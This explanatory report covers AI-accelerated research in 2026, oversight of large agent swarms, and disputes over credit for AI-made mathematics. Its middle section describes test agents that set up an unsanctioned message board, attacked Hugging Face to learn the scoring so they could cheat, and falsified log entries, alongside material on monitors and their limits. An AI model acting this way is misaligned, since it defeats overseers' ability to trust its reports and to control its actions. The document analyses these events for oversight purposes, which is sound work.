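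The doubling could be misleading. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. *Our latest work* reports that in November Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, though those two led its capabilities index.

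Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning properly either, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's researchers disagreed about some of the findings.

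The case for a doubling also depends partly on models the public hasn't seen. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model earlier gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could still see one jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

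### Why employees report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers very little weight because people gave them quickly and individual productivity gains are not the same as company-wide gains. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

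Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. If about 52% of the research process became 12 times as fast and the rest stayed the same, the whole process would be 1.9 times as fast.

The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each unit of code still needs as much other work as before, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that something else has changed, and people may now be writing code for ideas they would once have skipped. One commenter described something similar in product development, where easier coding let a team test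 more ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

### Whether faster research can keep accelerating

A doubling could be a one-off gain, or it could start a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep accelerating its own progress without more researchers or computing power.

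In their model, research produces more efficient algorithms, these produce more capable AI, and the more capable AI adds to the research. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **The return to research**, or how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this number is about 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** On the scale the researchers use, this is about 6.5.
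- **The effect of capability on research effort**, which nobody has measured well.

The third number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to produce that gain.

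To estimate the actual gain, the researchers compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and which they assume made engineers no more productive. Anthropic's staff had more recently reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. The researchers think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

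The later reports of twelvefold gains concern more capable models, so one can't put them directly into this calculation, but they show how much the answer depends on weak survey evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. Agents might run short of good data or of processors for experiments, or they might speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with the same structure as Amdahl's law. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need almost no computing power, the total falls only by about half. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down. They expect AI to help most where results are easy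 to check, so mathematics and programming could advance quickly while messier fields change slowly.

The overall pace of progress doesn't show whether the loop of AI improving AI has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, and below 1 its effect fades. A company could pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, or progress rapidly without reaching it. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

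Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could learn more by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. A cheaper version would use AI agents as the labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely help, a larger swarm of agents probably wouldn't help much either without more computing power for its experiments.

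## How people oversee many research agents

Nobody can follow what each of the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform is doing. A person responsible for that many can watch individual agents, the messages between them, or the group as a whole. An agent's log shows what that agent did, but not what others did with its results. The messages show how work moved between agents, but leave out most of the reasoning. Totals for the whole group, such as how much computing it uses or how many outside systems it contacts, may reveal a sudden change but not its cause.

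In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) note that developers designed most safety methods for a single powerful system. They warn that a group of agents can cause harm in ways that nobody could predict from the properties of its members.

### How well-behaved agents can make a badly behaved group

Suppose a hospital lets a swarm study its medical records as long as the patients stay anonymous. One agent removes the names but keeps the dates of birth and postcodes because the analysis needs them. A second agent downloads a public register of local residents to find out who lives near a factory. A third joins the two tables, which makes patients identifiable. Each agent has followed its brief, and a supervisor who read the three logs separately might approve all of them.

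It is also hard to say which agent was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". An agent may treat the others' agreement as permission, although none of them had the authority to give it.

Instructions can also change as agents pass them on. An orchestrator may turn "use only the records the ethics board approved" into "use the approved records", and a subagent may shorten that to "use the records". If each hand-off has a 95% chance of keeping a condition intact, the chance that it is still intact after five hand-offs is only about 77%.

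Mistakes spread in a similar way. One agent might guess that a sensor was recalibrated in March and write this in the shared log. If ten other agents repeat it in their reports, the next agent to read them finds what look like ten independent sources, though all ten rely on the same guess.

### The Hugging Face incident

All of these problems appeared in July 2026, in a group of agents that nobody had meant to create. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Flaws in the test made many of the tasks impossible. Some agents found a way to exchange messages on an unsanctioned board, and within a few hours more than 50 had joined. By 13 July, five days later, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About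 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. METR thinks the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat.

One agent soon became a coordinator for the group, handing out hundreds of assignments, at first about a fifth of all those on the board. Agents that accepted these often passed parts of the work on, and nine out of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. A supervisor who read only OpenAI's original prompts would not have known what these agents were doing. By 11 July other coordinators had become active and the first one's share had fallen to about a twentieth, so switching it off might not have stopped the attack. Activity dropped on 12 July, after many runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators METR identified,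 but by then the attack had also produced little that helped with the scoring.

The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in. They reasoned that it would help the group, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. One agent refused, according to LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, but the others carried on. Even if a tenth of agents refuse when tested one at a time, which might please a developer, the remaining 90% can still do the damage.

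About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that using copies of a single model could reduce misalignment within a group. In this case the copies cooperated readily, but on something no person wanted.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief, drawn from a paper about the test, that the scoring would check how they reached their answers. An early member of the board passed this on to the agent that became the first main coordinator. For more than a day, most of the board's activity went into getting around the supposed check, which OpenAI had never set up.

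This was a hacking test with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and OpenAI had not intended to release the main model, so the test can't show how often a swarm working on biology or mathematics would behave like this. But several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and there are reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

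METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. Some experiments were possible only because agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Testing a single agent may therefore underestimate what a group can do. But the agents never achieved their main goal of finding a general way to cheat, and METR can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

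### Thirteen thousand hours of reading

OpenAI wanted the agents in its mathematics runs to communicate, and it reported that they sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems. Reading each message for ten seconds, which is hardly enough to understand a mathematical claim, would take one person about 13,600 hours, or seven and a half years of full-time work. During the Navier–Stokes effort, the agents averaged between eight and nine messages a second. Keeping up at the same reading speed would have taken about 85 people reading at once, day and night.

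The messages are also only a small part of what the agents wrote. The runs produced about 300 billion output tokens, which would take about 15 million hours to read at 250 words a minute.

An obvious alternative is to read a random sample. How well this works depends on how common the problem is:

| Harmful messages among 4.9 million | Messages to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at ten seconds each |
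|---|---|---|
| 49,000 | about 300 | 50 minutes |
| 100 | about 145,000 | 400 hours |
| 1 | about 4.7 million | 12,900 hours |

Sampling can show what a swarm usually does, but it is a poor way to find a rare and dangerous act. Messages about the attack on Hugging Face were not rare. METR estimates that they made up about 60% of the messages on the board at the attack's height, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly have revealed it. But people can sample a message board only if they know it exists.

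Summaries are another way to reduce the reading, but METR's investigation shows the limits of trusting them. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent logs, many millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, one person would need about 130,000 hours to read them all. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in model credit. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which was also too much to check properly.

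One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, a summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the summary had, if anything, made the action sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it. The same confusion about permission had helped the attack spread. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

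METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. People can use summaries to choose which ten logs to open, but they still have to open them, and they won't find anything that all the summaries missed.

Automated monitors can at least check everything that agents do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring system that OpenAI expanded after the incident. Classifiers inspect a model's activity at every token and send possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about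 20% to the computing used by the monitored work.

The automated investigators are used because even a very accurate monitor raises many false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 4.9 million messages are harmful, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless messages. It raises about 5,000 alerts, and fewer than 2% of them are real. At ten minutes per alert, people would need more than 800 hours to review them. A second AI system can sort the alerts, but its mistakes then affect which ones people see.

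At the Navier–Stokes rate, a swarm would send about 31,000 messages in the hour it takes for both deadlines to pass. Stopping the agents takes much less time than deciding to stop them. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI now has a central control that can halt the output of its research agents within 35 seconds. It works on the whole group at once, without relying on a separate off switch for each research project.

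*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) concludes that guardrails have to be in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. In the hospital example, denying the agents access to the dates of birth would be much safer than relying on a monitor to notice when one of them joins the tables.

### One long record or many short messages

A lone agent avoids some of these difficulties. If a single agent had identified the patients, one log would contain all three steps in order. Overseers would know which agent to stop, and they wouldn't have to find out which other agents it had communicated with.

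But a single record isn't necessarily easy to understand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. An AI scientist good enough to replace a whole team could therefore leave a single log that nobody can interpret.

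Agents in a swarm have to share information in writing, which people can inspect. In practice this may not reveal much, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents did not share most of what they wrote. On the Hugging Face board, many messages were long strings of capitals and abbreviations, which METR found hard to interpret without much context. A laboratory could require its agents to write in plain sentences, but it would also have to check that the sentences matched what the agents did.

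A better argument for the swarm is that people can build it from narrow parts. Tomašev and colleagues trace this idea to Eric Drexler's 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model, in which he argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to a task, than from a single all-purpose agent. A narrow service is easier for a supervisor to test and needs access to very little. A service that searches the literature doesn't need to be able to order chemicals, and one that orders chemicals could work from a list a person has approved.

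The swarms of 2026 mostly don't work this way. A copy of Claude assigned to check references can still do everything else Claude can do. Each agent in OpenAI's cybersecurity test also had a narrow task, but hundreds of them ended up working on something else. Assigning a narrow task isn't enough to make such an agent narrow, so its designers have to restrict what it can access.

Even services that really are narrow can do more in combination. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them. Together they produce a financial report that none could have written alone. Twenty services form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all, so nobody can test every one. Knowing that each service is safe is therefore useful evidence about the whole system, but much about the system's safety remains unknown.

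To compare the two arrangements, researchers could give a lone agent and a swarm the same project, plant the same violations in both, and count how many violations human supervisors find in 20 hours. The results would probably depend on whether the violation happens within one agent's work or, as in the hospital example, only when several agents' work is combined.

### The researcher as manager

In Goldhaber and Hoogland's research fleet, the agents in charge of projects report to a human manager and ask for guidance. This can work only if they ask rarely. If each of 10,000 agents has one question a week and each answer takes five minutes, the answers take about 830 hours a week, which is full-time work for 21 managers. Agents can pass questions up through a hierarchy, but then an agent decides which ones reach a person.

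Asking for approval also slows the agents down. The Purdue researchers got their large body of results only after they stopped approving each step. Gusev and Bernal Neira now ask how people can stay in control of research they can't keep up with. They want institutions to decide in advance how to respond to particular capabilities.

A sensible compromise is to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that affect outsiders. An agent could then try a thousand proofs without approval but would need permission to email a hospital. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that a person check agents' outputs before they affect real-world systems.

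OpenAI's staff acted as managers in the Navier–Stokes effort, moving agents between problems and passing ideas from group to group. The effort showed that people can direct thousands of agents towards a result, but it didn't test whether they would notice a group that had abandoned its task, although OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout.

### Safety cases before training continues

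Some proposed checks come before the agents start work. One is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from industries where failures can kill people. The developer has to state why the system should be safe and support each step of the argument with evidence, rather than list the tests the system has passed.

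OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which one of the most advanced models learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

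IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* explains that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case and for any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. These rules address the problem of many hands among people. Without them, a research director and the safety team might each assume that the other had looked at a risk.

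The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can change them afterwards. METR had found falsified entries in about 7% of the logs from the Hugging Face incident. All were small tests by the agents, but investigators have little other evidence if they can't trust the logs.

A safety case for a swarm would also need to make claims about the group, for example that agents cannot contact anyone outside their own team, that their combined access is no greater than people intended, and that one command stops them all. OpenAI already tests the first claim by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

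By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. This shows that a company can adopt the procedure, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents incidents. OpenAI has shown that it will stop work after something goes wrong. After a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. For safety cases to work, managers must also be willing to stop when nothing has gone wrong yet.

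### Evaluators inside the company

A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in accepting it. Outside evaluators who work inside the company could check the case against the logs and question the staff. METR's six days at OpenAI are a partial test of this arrangement.

The visit shows how much an investigation depends on access. The investigators first planned to stay two days, with about 285 logs that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them many more logs, and they substantially revised their report. But they couldn't use the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and one that OpenAI requested. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment apart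 from free model credit. It says it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

One commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The commenter argued that the law should require this after serious incidents if companies won't grant it voluntarily. This seems reasonable, since investigators who depend on a company's invitation have to consider whether they will be invited again.

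The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants investigators to examine whether different copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's work at OpenAI did not cover the causes in training or the planned fixes, and it began more than two weeks after the attack had ended. It is therefore little evidence of whether an evaluator permanently based at a company would notice a swarm going wrong in time to stop it.

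### Rules for networks of agents

Safety cases and embedded evaluators depend on a company being responsible for the swarm. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about networks that nobody designed as a whole. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills that hire or consult one another. People might not notice when this happened, because each agent would still fail the tests for AGI on its own.

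One proposal has four layers of protection. The first is the design of the market where agents trade services, including its separation from the open internet and financial systems. The others are basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the network, and regulation. To detect a patchwork AGI, a monitor would look for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that have begun to exchange unusually large amounts of information.

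The layers should protect well together if they mostly fail for different reasons. An AI monitor built on the same model as the agents could weaken that protection, because it would probably share their blind spots.

Tomašev and colleagues proposed their framework for large networks that don't exist yet, and they haven't tested it. Parts of it could be tried on a research swarm now. A laboratory could let its agents buy services from one another in a closed environment, plant a few agents that try to collude, and measure how many of them each layer catches.

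It is less clear who would make everyone else use such protections. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran their swarms with only ordinary subscriptions, and they point out that anyone with access to the models can do the same. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases cover reinforcement learning but not what customers later do with the model. The company has also proposed common safety standards for developers whose models pass certain levels of capability, with monitorability as the main test at the first level. According to InfoCom, that proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments should play.

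## Credit, publication and the training of scientists

Scientists have long made somebody answer for a result by putting a name on it. Readers then know whom to ask about the paper, and universities know whom to promote. This has worked because a result usually took months or years to produce, and the person who produced it had checked it along the way. An agent can now draft a paper in an afternoon, and the agent's owner can submit the paper without reading it.

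### Habits that depend on slow work

Authors are expected to be able to defend their papers. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how their profession should adapt to AI. Their *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) says that unless a paper lists who did what, its authors should together understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if Lean or an AI system has checked it. Someone who submits an agent's proof without following it may deserve credit for choosing the question, but could explain a step to a reader only by asking another agent.

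Universities count papers partly because reading them takes a long time. The count is a crude measure of ability, but it has some value as long as each paper takes its author a lot of work. Once a draft takes only a few hours of computing, the count mostly reflects how many drafts someone chose to submit.

Peer review depends on researchers writing roughly as many reviews as their own submissions require. If every paper needs three referees, an author who submits two papers a year should review six. The two Purdue researchers had 22 complete drafts from their agents, so if they submitted them all, they would have to write 66 reviews between them. Editors also save time by rejecting papers with clumsy notation or missing references, which used to be signs that the author didn't know the field, but a language model can get both right in a paper whose argument is wrong.

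Graduate training has a similar problem. Supervisors try to find questions that nobody has answered but that a beginner could answer in a year or two, and agents are getting good at answering such questions.

Fields that rely on experiments have some protection from disputes over credit. Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation as José Penadés's team, but the team had done the experiments, so there was little doubt about whose discovery it was. In pure mathematics the proof is the whole result, which is probably why the first big dispute happened there.

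### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Much of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result belongs to people who were not in the race. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a way to study singularities without relying on computer simulations. He and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, combined infinitely many well-behaved flows to produce a singularity. According to Quanta Magazine, they had done this for a version of the Euler equations by 2023, but only with an outside force that was too irregular for the Millennium Prize problem and still had to be made smooth.

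Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on this approach for most of a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026, and by 22 August they had verified their proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force in Lean. They wanted to make it readable before publishing, but when they heard that OpenAI had learned of their progress, they rushed out three papers on 7 September. Buckmaster apologised for one of them, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about twelve hours later.

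In the statement he released with the papers, Buckmaster said he had asked OpenAI when it sent its first prompt. As Willison (2026) quotes him, the company eventually agreed that it did so after information about the pair's work had reached it. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, or given it access to them. He was told that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training. He further alleged that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck wanted to exclude Alpöge as an author because he works for Anthropic, and that Bubeck asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public.

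He stopped short of accusing the company of using the drafts. Point.md's *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume* reports that he said he had not seen OpenAI's proof and was only describing what the company had told him and offered him.

OpenAI says it approached the pair because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising their priority. It accepts that they were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it says it cannot rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

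The denial is about what people and agents looked at during the project, while the admission is about what went into the model beforehand. Both could be true even if some of the pair's ideas had reached the model through training.

The similarity between the two approaches to Navier–Stokes is weak evidence that this happened. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method. The company also gave some groups the versions of the problem that allow an outside force, to cover every version. But few mathematicians were working this way, and Buckmaster saw OpenAI's choice of the same route as a clear warning sign. Only someone with access to the training data could settle the question.

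Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, a rumour was enough to start the search, and that is a new problem for credit. Willison compares this to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. A company that puts 10,000 copies of a model on a problem runs the risk that they all share a blind spot. Hearing that a rival's model has succeeded makes that risk look much smaller and the spending easier to justify.

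Mathematicians could once talk about half-finished work because a rival would have needed months or years to catch up. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about two weeks trying to understand and rewrite their proof, and meanwhile a competitor overtook them on the larger problem. Others may respond by keeping quiet, publishing worse papers sooner, or giving up AI tools. Axios reports that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default and that users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out, but these protections only help researchers who know which settings apply to them.

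### The medallists' declaration and the advisory group

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They objected to AI companies using famous problems to test their models. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, in The Straits Times, quotes them as saying that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also complained that companies rush to announce solutions without making the new ideas clear or properly citing the people whose work they build on. They accepted that AI could speed up research and said the outcome would depend on the people in charge of it.

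One of the signatories was Terence Tao, who had been optimistic about AI in mathematics for years. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but did not sign the declaration. He writes in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others try to understand so that they can solve problems. He thought the declaration treated the first attitude as the correct one. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him.

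Gowers then joined the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members also include Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, OpenAI approached some of the members about setting up an advisory board, and they decided to create an independent group instead, though some news reports say that OpenAI formed it. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that they remain free to criticise in public, subject to the usual confidentiality.

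The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on what to do with a large collection of new results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says the group urged AI companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing.

### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

OpenAI published the collection on 6 October. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, all from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI reported how much computing the work took and summarised the model's reasoning for ten of the groups. But Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* notes that the company withheld the model's name and the prompts, despite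 the advisory group's recommendations.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, says that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, was the work of a swarm. The average result in the release took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most powerful chat service.

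People need far longer to check the results. At three working days per manuscript, the figure used earlier for the Purdue drafts, one person would need nearly ten years to check all 722.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a wrong sign had ruined an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

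Only three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, but that is weak evidence of a low error rate among those that nobody has checked closely. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. The Association for Human Mathematics, which a group of mathematicians launched in September, called the release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the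 release began a new era and mattered more than the Navier–Stokes proof.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. This would help researchers choose what to work on, and would show how selective the release was. Dividing the 372 published results by the 4,000 problems (about 9%) doesn't give a success rate, because one problem may have led to several results and the company published only those it considered significant.

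### Does a proof count before anyone understands it?

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, would consider most of this work unfinished. In a statement reproduced by the University of Edinburgh, he says the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics". On that view, a proof that nobody can follow is raw material for a discovery, which isn't complete until someone can explain why the result is true and use the idea elsewhere. OpenAI partly agrees, describing the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers.

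The strict version of this view seems too strong. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a mathematician can build on a theorem that Lean has checked without understanding its proof. But understanding matters more when choosing what to do next, because a bare answer gives little idea of which neighbouring problems the same method might solve. Agents may get better at making that choice, and research could then continue without people understanding it. The argument would then be more about who decides what is worth studying than about whether to call the work "science".

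Mathematicians issued the *Leiden Declaration* in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration came partly from the worry, described in UC San Diego Today, that researchers will favour questions because machines can handle them rather than because the answers matter.

### What a student learns from a hard problem

When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He began by writing down the gaps between cubes. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the gaps are 7, 19, 37 and 61. He then took the gaps between those numbers, which are 12, 18 and 24, and saw that they rise by 6 each time. With fourth powers, the process ends in a constant 24, and with *n*th powers it ends in 1 × 2 × … × *n*. He got nowhere near a proof, but he later understood this part of mathematics much better because he had discovered it himself.

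Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, which didn't spoil the exercise. So students can still learn from a problem that an agent has solved. But a doctoral student also needs a new result to graduate and get a job. Buckmaster says that OpenAI's October release wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. Nobody seems to have counted how many, but a student three years into a thesis can't easily start again.

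The mathematicians who met at Harvard want universities to put less weight on being first to prove something, especially when AI tools could find the proof with little effort. They would give credit for independent proofs and partial progress, even if an AI system had covered the same ground, and for good questions, Lean libraries and readable versions of machine-made proofs. They also suggest letting job applicants leave future plans out of their research statements, because a detailed plan has become risky to share if any reader with a strong model could carry it out first.

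A weakness of this proposal is that agents may also learn to write good explanations. OpenAI has promised better exposition in its next releases. If universities start counting expository papers, they could soon have as many of them as theorems. An hour of questions at a blackboard would be harder to fake, and hiring committees could give it more weight, though it takes far more of their time than counting papers.

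Companies are competing with universities for researchers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and specialised start-ups. These jobs give some young researchers another career option, but the departures leave universities with fewer people to teach students and check what the agents produce.

### Where to publish machine-made work

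The Harvard group lists repositories for AI-generated results among the new places to publish. A separate venue would protect ordinary journals from a flood of submissions and make clear to readers that the results were AI-generated. But if it had lower status, people would have a reason to hide how much of a paper an agent wrote. Sorting papers by the checks they have passed might work better. Readers could then see whether Lean had accepted the proof, whether a person had compared the formal statement with the claim, and whether anyone could explain the argument.

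Agents could also run their own research community, publishing, reviewing and building on one another's papers. Jeff Clune, one of the AI Scientist's developers, hopes they will. Agents don't need jobs or prizes, so citations would serve only to direct attention to useful work. But reviewers running on similar models could approve the same mistakes, and later papers would then cite them. People would still need to test a sample of the results independently.

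### Who can pay for a discovery

Of the two best-known swarm results of 2026, the Navier–Stokes result took about 4,200 times as many output tokens as the zeta result. The October results and an earlier set of ten from an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra show how much can also be done with far less computing.

| Work | How the agents worked | Output tokens | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Groups of agents, one with about 10,000 | 130 billion | $6.5 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices |
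| Zeros of the zeta function | An orchestrator and about 60 subagents | 31 million | $1,550 at the same prices |
| Ten problems, summer 2026 | An internal version of GPT-6 Astra | Not given | About $2,000 in total at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, according to OpenAI |
| October release | Mostly one agent and one prompt per result | Not given | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |

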